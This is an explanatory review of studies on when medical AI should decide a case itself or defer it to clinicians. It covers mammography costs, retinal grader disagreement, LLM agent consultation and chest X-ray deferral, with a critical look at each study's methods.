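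Delegation is not the cheapest strategy when the AI is too inaccurate or too accurate. An inaccurate AI can identify few women whose risk is low enough to leave their mammograms to it, so its fee is mostly wasted and radiologists should read every mammogram. Above some level of accuracy, the AI's false alarms and misses cost less than the radiologists' fees and errors, and automation becomes cheapest. That level is higher where radiologists are more accurate. If cancer is rare and radiologists are not very accurate, the cheapest strategy can switch directly from radiologists alone to automation as the AI improves.

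Legal liability can also change the choice, because courts might treat an AI as a commercial product and hold it to a stricter standard than a doctor. If a cancer the AI missed cost twice as much as one a radiologist missed, the threshold above would fall to about 1 in 4,000, and the AI would clear fewer women. If the difference were large enough, using radiologists alone would be cheapest.

Ahsen and colleagues tested the model on 25,657 mammograms that 18 algorithms had scored in a public competition. With cheap AI and the lower litigation cost, delegation to the best algorithm cost $343.69 per woman, 31% less than using radiologists alone (the paper's abstract gives 30.1%). With expensive AI and the higher litigation cost, the saving was 17.5%, and delegation was the cheapest strategy only with the four most accurate algorithms.

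Several of the prices are doubtful. The litigation figure is meant to allow for the chance that a missed cancer leads to a successful claim, but the researchers used the average payment in malpractice claims. This in effect assumes that every missed cancer leads to a payment. With the price of follow-up at its midpoint, if fewer than about 43% of missed cancers led to a payment, sending every woman home without looking at her images would be cheaper than having radiologists read them all. No screening programme would accept that conclusion, which follows because the model counts harm to the patient only if the organisation has to pay for it.

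The radiologist's fee also appears to include taking the images, which is still necessary when the AI reads them. In Canada, interpretation accounts for roughly a third of the cost of a screening mammogram, and a third of $167 would be about $56. The AI's fee is the competition's prize money divided by the number of test mammograms, which has little to do with what a vendor would charge. The researchers also chose the best thresholds on the same samples they used to calculate the costs, and each sample contained only about 32 cancers, so the savings are probably somewhat too high.

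### How the ranking depends on the price of a read

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, included the harm to patients. They simulated 100,000 women invited to British screening from the age of 50 and followed them until death. They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and valued each QALY at £20,000. They took the AI's accuracy from a large prospective trial in Sweden.

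| Strategy | Change in lifetime cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman | Net benefit per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers (current practice) | – | – | – | 1,545 |
| One reader and AI | −£31.07 | +0.00019 | £35 | 1,506 |
| Two readers and AI | +£72.79 | +0.00023 | −£68 | 1,491 |
| AI only | −£159.55 | +0.00009 | £161 | 1,535 |

Using AI alone ranks first, even though it prevents fewer deaths than the other two AI strategies. The QALY gains are worth less than £5 per woman in every case, so the ranking depends almost entirely on costs. None of these strategies sorts women by their AI score, so the evaluation does not show where hybrid reading would rank.

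The costs include cancer treatment and tests after a recall, which are large enough to affect the ranking. Adding AI to two readers costs £5.91 per screen for the licence, computing and oversight. That comes to about £41 at most over seven routine screens, but the total cost rose by £73. Most of the remaining £32, which is as much as the whole saving from replacing one reader, must come from extra arbitration, tests and treatment. When Hill and Roadevin varied prices one at a time, the only price they raised was that of the AI, and using AI alone still ranked first even when that price doubled.

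The price of a read may matter more. Hill and Roadevin used £25.11 per read, based on salaries, staff mix and workload. One minute of a radiologist's time costs about £1.51, using their average salary of £113,962 and the 1,260-hour working year that Hovda and colleagues used for Norway. At that rate, £25.11 would pay for nearly 17 minutes, but the measured reads took less than one minute on average. Some of the difference may reflect time that screening staff spend on other duties. The table shows how the price of a read affects the saving per screen after subtracting £5.91 for the AI, excluding arbitration and everything downstream.

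| Strategy | Reads avoided per woman | Saving at £25.11 per read | Saving at £1.51 per read | Price at which AI pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader and AI | 1 | £19.20 | −£4.40 | £5.91 |
| Hybrid reading | 0.76 | £13.22 | −£4.76 | £7.76 |
| AI only | 2 | £44.31 | −£2.89 | £2.96 |

At the lower price, none of the strategies saves money on reading. Any financial case for the AI would then depend on better detection, fewer recalls or the value of scarce radiologists' time in other work.

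*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) uses a low price of this kind, €2.70 per read, which is a radiologist's hourly cost of €79 divided by 29 examinations an hour. In its main strategy, two radiologists read the 30% of examinations with the highest AI scores and one reads the rest. For a thousand women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, this avoids 11,810 reads worth €20,703. The AI licence costs €20,840, slightly more than the saving on reading.

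In the model, the strategy still saves €59,320 overall because AI finds more cancers at screening, when treatment is cheaper and more often successful. The detection rates come from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. Lyth and colleagues assumed that every additional cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared between screening rounds, which roughly halves the number of interval cancers. According to Shafie and colleagues, later results from the trial showed an interval cancer rate no worse than with double reading. That is a weaker finding than a halving, so the true downstream saving could be much smaller.

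Lyth and colleagues also modelled a strategy closer to deferral, in which the AI alone decides the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores and one radiologist reads the others. Compared with their main strategy, it saves about €30,000 more in screening costs per thousand women but gains 5.6 fewer QALYs, which are worth €280,000 at their benchmark of €50,000 per QALY. Keeping a radiologist on every examination is therefore the better option in the Swedish model, while removing all radiologists is better in the British model. Cheaper reads explain part of this difference, and health effects explain the rest. The main Swedish strategy gains 10.8 QALYs per thousand women, while the British strategies gain at most 0.23.

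### Who is left in the queue

A fixed price per deferred case also assumes that deferral leaves the mix of patients unchanged. In the Norwegian data, dismissing the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores would raise the share with cancer, including interval cancers, from about 0.8% of all examinations to 2.3% of those left for radiologists. Hybrid reading has a different effect because the AI also recalls women on its own, and cancers made up 0.86% of the examinations it deferred and 0.98% of those it decided. Radiologists' recall rates and reading times could change with the mix, which studies of past decisions cannot measure.

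*Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) used ultrasound images of 811 Brazilian patients, 265 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. A model scored two images of each patient and averaged the scores. The rejector deferred the patients whose average was closest to 0.5. Its cut-off, chosen on separate patients, was meant to leave about 90% to the AI.

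The AI decided 94.1% of the benign cases itself but only 83.4% of the cancers, and deferred the rest. Cancers made up 57.9% of the 76 deferred patients, compared with 32.7% of all patients. A clinic that expected the overall cancer rate among deferred patients would therefore underestimate how many biopsies and urgent appointments they would need.

The number of patients sent for review was also hard to predict. When the researchers set the cut-off using patients from other scanners, the AI kept between 92.5% and 95.9% of patients instead of the planned 90%. A clinic that expected to review 10% would have received between 4% and 7.5%.

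Nazarov and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the two image scores helps to identify errors. Disagreement added little, partly because the average already limits how far apart the scores can be. If the average is 0.9, they can differ by at most 0.2. When the rejector deferred about 10% of patients, it left 67 errors among the 731 it kept, whether or not it used disagreement. Deferring the same number at random would have left about 85.

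When the cut-off was chosen on separate patients, the AI deferred 44 of the 265 cancers to doctors and labelled another 46 benign. The system would have missed those 46 even if the doctors had diagnosed every deferred patient correctly. Neither the share of patients deferred nor the doctors' accuracy on deferred cases shows these errors.

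## Doctors who disagree about diabetic eye disease

A hospital needs past cases with reference labels to estimate how often a doctor will err on a case, but most of its cases have none. It may still have answers from two or more doctors on the same case, so it might use inter-expert disagreement, the extent to which experts who judge a case independently give different answers, as a substitute for error. Photographs of the retina are a good way to test whether this works, because researchers have collected both separate grades from many doctors and a reference label for the same images.

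The international scale for diabetic retinopathy has five grades: 1 is no disease, 2 mild, 3 moderate, 4 severe and 5 proliferative, when abnormal new blood vessels grow. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) notes that many screening programmes reduce these grades to one decision, whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In the studies below, patients at grade 3 or above are "referable".

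### Measures of disagreement and error

Suppose three doctors separately grade five photographs. A panel of other specialists then discusses each photograph until everyone agrees on a grade. This adjudicated grade is the reference label.

| Photograph | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Adjudicated grade | Share of differing pairs | Average distance from adjudicated grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
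| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Three doctors form three pairs per photograph, and 5 of the 15 pairs differ. Some of the agreement in the other ten could be luck, which a statistic called kappa tries to remove:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

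Cohen's kappa measures how much two doctors agree beyond chance. Doctors 1 and 2 agree on four photographs out of five, or 0.8. If each assigned grades at random but kept their own mix of grades, their expected agreement would be 0.36, so their kappa is (0.8 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.69. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance in a larger group. For all three doctors, the observed agreement is 0.67, the chance agreement is 0.37 and kappa is 0.47.

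Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. Two doctors who each refer 5% of patients and agree on 95% of all patients have a kappa of only 0.47, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance.

Neither the share of differing pairs nor the kappa between doctors uses the adjudicated grade, so neither measures error. On photograph B, for example, the doctors agree perfectly and all miss moderate disease. For a yes/no referral decision, if each doctor errs independently with probability e, two doctors differ with probability 2e(1 − e). This is 0.32 whether e is 0.2 or 0.8, so doctors can disagree equally often on a photograph that most get right and on one that most get wrong.

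The formula holds only if the doctors judge the photograph independently. If Doctor 2 can see Doctor 1's grade and copies it whenever she is unsure, they will agree more often, but her grade adds little information.

### How specialists settle a grade

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists produced adjudicated grades for 1,813 usable photographs. Each specialist first graded alone, and the three then discussed the photographs they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

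Working alone, each specialist correctly cleared about 99% of the photographs without moderate or worse retinopathy but found only 74% to 82% of those with it. A majority vote of the three found 88%. Of the 210 photographs finally graded moderate or worse, 25 had been graded too low for referral by majority vote, including 22 graded as having no retinopathy. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs and raised it on 97, so the specialists' errors were mostly overlooked disease.

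A kappa between a doctor's grades and the adjudicated grades measures error, but it can hide differences in how many referable cases are missed, which is the error that matters most. Krause and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily. One specialist and the majority vote both scored 0.91, although the specialist missed 18% of the referable photographs and the majority vote missed 12%.

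Three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade. In 36% of these cases, they had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the first sign of the disease. In 20%, the dispute was over an artefact, such as dust on the lens, that looked like a lesion. In another 16%, it was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

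Because the specialists discussed only disputed photographs, they could not correct an error that all three had made. If the doctors in the table had also formed the panel, photograph B would have kept a grade of 1 and its distance would have been zero. Comparing doctors with adjudicated grades can therefore understate their errors where they agree. The specialists also reported that they had been more precise during adjudication than doctors usually are in practice. A hospital that defers a photograph to one busy doctor should expect less accuracy than the panel's. A panel takes more time, however, as arbitration does in breast screening.

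### Predicting disagreement from the photograph

Most photographs have a grade from only one doctor, so a hospital cannot see whether a second would have disagreed. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained a network to predict this from the image. Their measure of disagreement is

U = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of doctors who gave a particular grade and the sum runs over the five grades. U is the probability that two grades drawn at random differ. For photograph C it is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44, lower than the share of differing pairs because a random draw can pick the same doctor twice. The researchers counted disagreement as high when U exceeded 0.3. For a photograph with two or three grades, any difference at all is enough.

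U can also be calculated from the probabilities given by a classifier trained on the doctors' grades, but Raghu and colleagues proved that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the network lacks. For example, two equally common kinds of patient might have indistinguishable photographs but different medical histories, so that 90% of doctors would refer the first kind and 10% the second. U is 0.18 for both kinds, but the classifier gives them all a referral probability of 50%, which makes U 0.5. A network trained directly on disagreement learns the correct value because the average U in its training examples is 0.18.

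In this dataset, the missing information may have been fine detail rather than medical history. Krause and colleagues gave their graders full-resolution images, while the network received images of 587 by 587 pixels. Direct prediction also performed best in a test on artificially blurred pictures of house numbers, where no information was hidden, so the theorem probably doesn't fully explain its advantage.

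The table shows the best AU-ROC for each approach, in percent. The last two rows come from a smaller set of photographs, each with an adjudicated grade and typically more than ten individual grades.

| What the network had to predict | Using a classifier's output | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors disagree | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Doctors' grades are far apart | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Majority grade differs from adjudicated grade | 79.0 | 81.0 |
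| Doctors' referral decision differs from the adjudicated one | 85.5 | 86.2 |

Direct prediction was better in every row, but by less than one point for the referral decision. The third row, which matters more for deferral, shows that a network trained only on disagreement could also predict where the majority was wrong, so disagreement and majority error are related in practice. Part of this relation may come from the adjudication, if panels mostly looked for errors where doctors had disagreed.

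The researchers also ranked the photographs by the average distance between the doctors' grades and the adjudicated grade. The best direct predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the true ranking, about the same as a ranking based on five doctors' grades. The researchers described the classifier approach as equivalent to four doctors, although its best version had a correlation of 0.66, midway between the results for four and five.

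### Effort as a variable

A prediction of disagreement does not settle who should decide the case. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu and colleagues write f(x, k) for the human error on case x after k units of effort, such as k doctors' grades, and g(x) for the algorithm's error. With a budget of B units, the aim is to

minimise Σ g(x) over the automated cases + Σ f(x, k) over the deferred cases

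while the total effort on deferred cases stays within B. Finding the best k for every case is hard, so the researchers gave all deferred cases the same amount. They ranked cases by the triage score, f minus g, and automated those with the highest scores. If the budget allows one grade per photograph and the algorithm takes two-thirds of them, each of the others can have three grades.

The score does not include a review fee because the budget limits effort instead. Zhan's glaucoma router uses a similar difference but adds each reader's fee.

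The next example has a budget of three grades for three photographs. If each doctor errs independently with probability e, the majority vote of three doctors is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³.

| Photograph | One doctor's error | Error of a majority of three | Algorithm's error | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | Algorithm |
| Faint lesion that most doctors see | 20% | 10.4% | 15% | Three doctors |
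| Lesion that most doctors miss | 60% | 64.8% | 15% | Algorithm |

The expected number of errors is 0.82 with one doctor per photograph and 0.31 with the algorithm alone. It falls to about 0.26 if the algorithm grades the first and third photographs and all three doctors grade the second. If only one doctor is available for the second photograph, the algorithm should grade it instead. Extra opinions make the result worse on the third photograph, because doctors usually make the same mistake there and a majority vote makes that mistake more likely.

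To test the idea on real photographs, Raghu and colleagues estimated the probability that doctors, and the algorithm, would be wrong about each one. For doctors, this was the share whose referral decision differed from the adjudicated one. The algorithm's raw scores were unreliable as probabilities, so the researchers used only the ranking the scores produced. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew one doctor's grade per photograph, counted the referrals and let the algorithm refer the same number from the top of its ranking. The algorithm's error probability for a photograph was the share of rounds in which its decision was wrong. Only the cut-off changes between rounds, so the algorithm misses a diseased eye near the bottom of the ranking almost every time, which gives that photograph an error probability close to 1.

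Both calculations need adjudicated grades, which new photographs lack. The researchers therefore trained two small networks to estimate the errors from the image. For the "human error" network, they split each photograph's grades into two halves and labelled the photograph by whether the halves led to the same referral decision. The network learned to predict disagreement, but the triage score used its output as the human error. It gave one value per photograph, whatever the number of doctors.

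Even this rough estimate reduced the error rate from the algorithm's 4% to about 3.5%. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error reduced it considerably more, so most of the possible gain probably depends on better estimates.

The networks set aside 44% of the photographs and made no errors on them. These would be worth automating even if a hospital considered an algorithm's error much worse than a doctor's. However, the researchers found the cutoff for this group by checking the answers. If the test set was the 1,813 photographs of Krause and colleagues, 44% is about 800, and even with no errors in 800 photographs, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

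On a second dataset without adjudicated grades, half of each photograph's grades served as the reference label. The algorithm's error rate rose to about 10%, and dividing the work between the algorithm and doctors still helped. But in one of three training runs, two early errors cut the error-free group from 24% of the photographs to 10%. Ranking photographs by the algorithm's own uncertainty worked slightly better there than ranking them with the trained networks.

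### When disagreement is a reason to defer

The first study treats predicted disagreement as a reason to ask another doctor, while in the second it raises the triage score and makes the algorithm more likely to keep the case. Both approaches can be right, because one doctor may be unreliable on a photograph that three doctors would judge correctly.

Under the formula for a majority of three, two extra opinions reduce the error rate by e(1 − e)(1 − 2e), where e is each doctor's error rate. The reduction is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when each doctor errs about 21% of the time, and two doctors then disagree on a third of photographs. Disagreement is greatest when each doctor errs half the time, but the extra opinions don't help there because the majority is also wrong half the time. A rejector that sends the most disputed photographs to a panel could therefore spend its budget where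 voting helps least.

Discussion can do better than a vote if one doctor has noticed something the others missed. A microaneurysm is hard to spot but easy to confirm once someone points it out, which may be why the retina specialists so often overruled their own majority. Some disagreement also arises because individual doctors are inconsistent. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction* cites a tuberculosis study in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier answers 20% of the time. More reads can average out this inconsistency.

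Some of the retina specialists had referred patients with fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, while the protocol set the limit at one. A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The specialists resolved the disagreement by adopting the protocol's limit. Further looking could not have settled it, because they disagreed about the rules.

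Such differences exist even between official documents. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) turned four published grading texts into logical rules and applied them to annotated photographs. In one dataset, the English screening rules and a 2017 version of the international scale led to different referral decisions for 26.8% of the eyes on which both gave an answer. Two doctors would disagree about those eyes if each followed a different one of these two texts perfectly. The texts also have gaps. Under the English rules, an eye whose only abnormality is a fatty deposit outside the central retina has no retinopathy grade.

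That percentage is based on the assumption that none of the retinas was swollen, which a colour photograph cannot show. Without this assumption, Rovai and Rovai could not settle any of the disagreements that involved the English rules. For an eye in one of those disagreements, a scan that measures retinal thickness would be a better use of money than another doctor's opinion of the same photograph.

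In other fields, doctors may disagree about what good care is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes clinical experts' conflicting safety ratings of mental-health AI to different clinical philosophies, which averaging the ratings cannot reconcile. A hospital that defers such cases has to decide whose approach to follow, and its choice of reviewer may already determine the answer.

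Disagreement among doctors is still a useful warning. In Krause and colleagues' data, doctors differed more often on photographs that turned out to show referable disease, where a miss does the most harm. But the algorithm should keep a case, however much the doctors disagree about it, if the algorithm would be wrong only 15% of the time and each doctor would be wrong half the time.

### How many doctors an AI is worth

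An AI that outperforms one doctor may still do worse than a panel of doctors. Resnick, Kong and colleagues, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, measure this with rater equivalence, the smallest number of independent human raters whose combined answer scores as well as the AI's. They simulate panels of increasing size from existing answers, score each panel against raters who were not on it, and find the size at which the panel's score matches the AI's.

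None of the researchers' examples is medical. A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was equivalent to 4.24 raters before they corrected its probabilities and 7.63 after. A classifier of news credibility was equivalent to less than one rater (0.48). Reddit votes, used to predict which of two pictures people would prefer, were equivalent to 2.39 raters. A panel of 2.39 has three raters for 39% of items and two for the rest.

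The result depends heavily on how the panel combines its answers. When Resnick and colleagues used the raw share of votes as a probability, the rater equivalence of the Reddit votes rose from 2.39 to 11.41. This method treats a small panel that agrees as completely certain, so the scoring penalises it severely when it is wrong. An AI compared with that panel then looks better only because the panel scores worse.

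Rater equivalence can help a hospital choose how many doctors should review each deferred case. If an AI performs as well as a panel of 2.4 doctors, replacing its answer with one doctor's would make decisions worse on average. But rater equivalence is an average over all cases. The retinal algorithm made fewer errors than a single doctor, so by that standard it was equivalent to more than one. Doctors were still more reliable on about 5% of the photographs, and the rejector has to identify those.

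An AI's measured accuracy also depends on the reference labels. Suppose human labels are right in 90 of 100 cases. An AI that is always right matches the labels in 90 cases, but so does an AI that repeats the humans' 10 mistakes and makes 10 others, although it is right in only 80. Resnick and colleagues therefore advise testing against an objective outcome, such as a biopsy or long-term follow-up, wherever one exists. They show that even when agreement between raters is high, a score against their labels may not be close to the true score.

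### Agreement between AI agents after they consult

Some AI systems imitate a panel by having several language-model agents answer the same question, and they could defer to a clinician when the agents disagree. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement is still a useful signal for deferring after the agents have consulted one another. Three agents with different specialist roles answered medical exam questions separately. Each then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again.

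Before consultation, agreement predicted errors moderately well, with an AU-ROC of 62% to 69% across three models and two sets of questions. After consultation, the AU-ROC was 54% to 57%, where 50% is chance. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers that were unanimous from the start were right 81% to 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for answers that became unanimous after a two-to-one split, even though the final votes were the same.

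The loss occurred because dissenting agents switched to the majority's answer almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong. A lone dissenter switched in 59% to 72% of cases when it was right and in 63% to 78% when it was wrong. In a simulation where only the wrong dissenters switched, the agents became just as unanimous, but their agreement remained useful for identifying errors.

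With Qwen3-32B, one of the models, the agents' first votes on the US exam were unanimous on 81% of questions and unanimously wrong on 8% of all questions. After consultation, they were unanimous on 97% and unanimously wrong on 15%. A system that defers whenever the agents disagree would therefore send clinicians about 19 of every 100 questions if it used the first votes and about 3 if it used the final ones. Using the first votes would mean 16 more reviews, and the system would give about 7 fewer wrong answers on its own. If the clinicians were always right, the extra reviews would be worthwhile as long as each cost less than about 44% as much as an error.

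Using three different models made the first votes more informative, but consultation still made unanimous answers less reliable on the Vietnamese questions, where 86% were right before consultation and 74% after. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the first votes to decide when to defer, and letting agents consult only when they disagree. Their models had 8 to 70 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current ones, which may be better at recognising when a dissenter is right.

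A panel of doctors adjudicates a photograph by discussing it until everyone agrees, so only the grades from before the discussion show which photographs were hard to grade. A hospital that stores only the final grade loses the data it would need to predict whether doctors will disagree about the next patient.

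## Chest X-rays read by real radiologists

Most rejectors that learn from an expert's errors have been trained on simulated experts. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Collab-CXR, which contains chest X-ray reads by 227 real radiologists, with and without help from an AI. Researchers have since used the dataset to test a third option for the rejector, deferring a case and also showing the radiologist the AI's answer.

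### The reads and how long they took

The dataset covers 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. For each X-ray, a radiologist used sliders to give the probability of up to 104 findings and said which ones needed treatment or follow-up. The AI model, CheXpert, gave probabilities for 14 findings from the image alone. Radiologists read the X-rays under four conditions, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history.

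Most of the radiologists read 60 different cases each. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Altogether, the radiologists made 20,960 reads, or about 65 per X-ray. Five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the reference labels. A finding counts as present if the average of the probabilities they gave it is above one half.

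Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) analyse the experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Reads took 167 seconds on average (standard deviation 156 seconds), about four times as long as a Norwegian mammogram read, probably in part because of the sliders. Among the radiologists who came back for four sessions, reads were about 80 seconds shorter in the last session than in the first. A review fee based on the first session would therefore be much too high for practised users. Seeing the AI's probabilities made reads about 4% longer.

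### Why the AI's help did not raise accuracy

On the two broad findings that Agarwal and colleagues focused on, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when specialists' labels were the reference. It was more accurate than only 43% when the reference was the average answer of the other participants who had seen the clinical history.

Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, although their answers moved towards the AI's. Seeing them made radiologists' answers more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the average distance between radiologists' probabilities and the reference label by 4%.

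To explain this, the researchers fitted a formula for how radiologists change their minds. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds without AI)

The evidence from an AI output is the logarithm of how many times more often the AI gives such an output when the finding is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who combined this evidence correctly with their own would give both a weight of 1, but would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image.

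Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI's output is four times as common when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the output reflects something she missed, and that evidence is independent of hers, the correct probability is 50%. If it reflects only a shadow she has already taken into account, the correct probability is still 20%. The formula gives 30% in both cases, so she adjusts too little in the first case and too much in the second.

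Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with AI help should decide each case, based on the AI's probability. They set the review fee at $10, roughly what they had paid per read, and counted a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. However much a miss costs, radiologists should see no more than about half of the cases, most of them without the AI's help. Compared with sending every X-ray to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate of these policies makes fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per case.

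The researchers repeated the calculation with a fee based on the expected reading time at each level of the AI's probability and got similar results. This suggests that the AI's probability predicts little of the large variation in reading time. A rejector would need other information to tell an X-ray that takes one minute to read from one that takes five.

### Deferral with guidance

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used the same reads in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* and came to a more favourable view of AI help. For each of 14 conditions on each X-ray, their rejector chooses between the AI's answer, an unguided radiologist and a radiologist who sees the AI's output. The AI stays fixed, as in other two-stage training.

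They repeated the test on two larger collections, CheXpert (the X-rays used to train the AI of the same name) and VinDr-CXR. The table gives the share of correct answers for the best version of each type of rejector.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Ordinary learning to defer | Deferral with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
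| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The best rejector on Collab-CXR was a small neural network that predicted whether each option would give the right answer. It deferred 38.2% of its decisions. A network trained with a formal surrogate loss, of the kind Mao and colleagues developed, reached an accuracy of only 94.4%. Adding image features reduced the small network's accuracy to between 93.1% and 94.4%, probably because 324 images are too few to learn from.

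The small network also reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the condition. With that input, it can only assign one preferred reader to each of the 14 conditions, regardless of the patient, so it cannot pick out the patients whose X-rays are hard to read.

Such a list should have helped ordinary learning to defer too. The AI was clearly better than the unguided radiologists on some conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. Since their average accuracies were almost equal, the radiologists must have been better on others, and choosing the better of the two for each condition would have beaten both. Ordinary learning to defer got 92.0%, the same as the AI alone, so its rejector may have left nearly everything to the AI. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting. If they are right, part of the gap between 92.0% and 97.5% comes from a failure of training, so guidance adds less than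 the full gap.

Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most findings are absent. Across the findings for which the AI made predictions, the five specialists judged only about 4% to be present. By their labels, a system that always answered "absent" would be right about 96% of the time, better than every Collab-CXR figure in the table except the last. Sun and colleagues do not report how many findings each system missed.

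The deferral rate of 38.2% corresponds to about five of the 14 conditions on an average X-ray, so it does not mean that radiologists could skip 62% of the X-rays. A rejector that used only the condition's name would defer the same few conditions for every patient, so a radiologist would have to open every image. Even if the deferrals fell at random, only about one X-ray in 850 would have none. Answering five questions instead of 14 may save some time, but most of the review fee would remain.

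The two larger datasets have no reads made with AI help, so Sun and colleagues simulated the AI and the guided radiologist by reversing correct answers with a probability that depended on the condition. In all but 7% to 14% of cases, they set the guided radiologist's accuracy between those of the AI and the unguided radiologist. The guided radiologist is therefore never the most accurate option on average in those cases, which leaves little for guidance to add. Guidance alone can't easily explain the gain of 3.8 percentage points on CheXpert. Some of it may come from differences between the rejectors, or from using the AI's answer to recognise cases the AI was likely to get wrong.

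### One composite radiologist

Different radiologists read different X-rays, which makes it hard to train a rejector on each person's errors. Sun and colleagues say that up to ten radiologists read each image and that a separate rejector for each radiologist would have had too little data to learn from. They therefore combined the radiologists' answers for each image and condition into one probability, which they treated as the answer of a single composite radiologist.

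Averaging the radiologists' estimates hides disagreement and can hide error. Suppose seven of ten radiologists put the probability of a collapsed lung at 0.8, the other three put it at 0.2, and the lung has collapsed. Their average is 0.62, so the composite radiologist is right. But a hospital that defers the case to whoever is on duty has a 30% chance of getting the wrong answer. The composite answer also took ten reads, while the hospital would pay for one.

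Pooling also removes the information needed to decide which radiologists to guide. In the original experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with AI help. A 2024 analysis of the same data, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit.

DeCCaF can learn from such incomplete records without pooling, and so can the method that Nguyen, Do and Carneiro tested on pathologists. The pathology test also used real clinicians' answers on medical images, although Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first to do so.

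*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating every expert separately can cause a different problem. When a classifier and a rejector for several experts train together, the classifier underfits because the system also has to learn which expert to trust. Under the usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, if the correct label is certain and one expert is right 90% of the time, the ideal output for that label is 1/1.9, or 0.53. With ten such experts, it is 1/10. The proposed remedy is to select one reliable expert for each training case, which makes the problem resemble the one with a single expert. Two-stage training avoids this damage to the classifier.

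### When the next reader is unknown

A hospital may not know which radiologist will read a deferred case, or may have just hired one whose answers were not in the training data. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating each expert E as a random draw from a population. Its rejector takes both the case x and a description of the expert as inputs. The best rule is the general comparison without a review fee, using the error probability of the expert on duty.

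A simpler version uses the average error probability of all experts in the population. Even this average differs from Sun and colleagues' composite radiologist. In the collapsed lung example, the average expert is right 70% of the time but the composite is always right, so pooling the answers makes deferral look better than it is.

Knowing which radiologist is on duty can change the decision to defer. Suppose two radiologists work equally often, and on a certain kind of X-ray one is right 98% of the time and the other 84%. Their average is 91%, so a decision based only on this average would leave all of these cases to an AI that is right 92% of the time. If the rejector knows who is on duty, it can defer when the better radiologist is working and otherwise leave the case to the AI, which raises accuracy to 95%.

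The rejector uses a small set of cases with reference labels, already judged by a new expert, to describe that expert. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could make a few "warm-up" diagnoses on old cases before starting work. One version of their method adjusts the rejector using these answers. Another gives more weight to the warm-up cases that most resemble the new case, so a radiologist's answers on fractures count for more when the next X-ray may show a fracture.

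Twenty warm-up reads at 167 seconds each take a radiologist almost an hour. They still give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a radiologist who is right 90% of the time. The rejector therefore has to rely heavily on what it has learned about other radiologists, which works only if the new radiologist resembles them.

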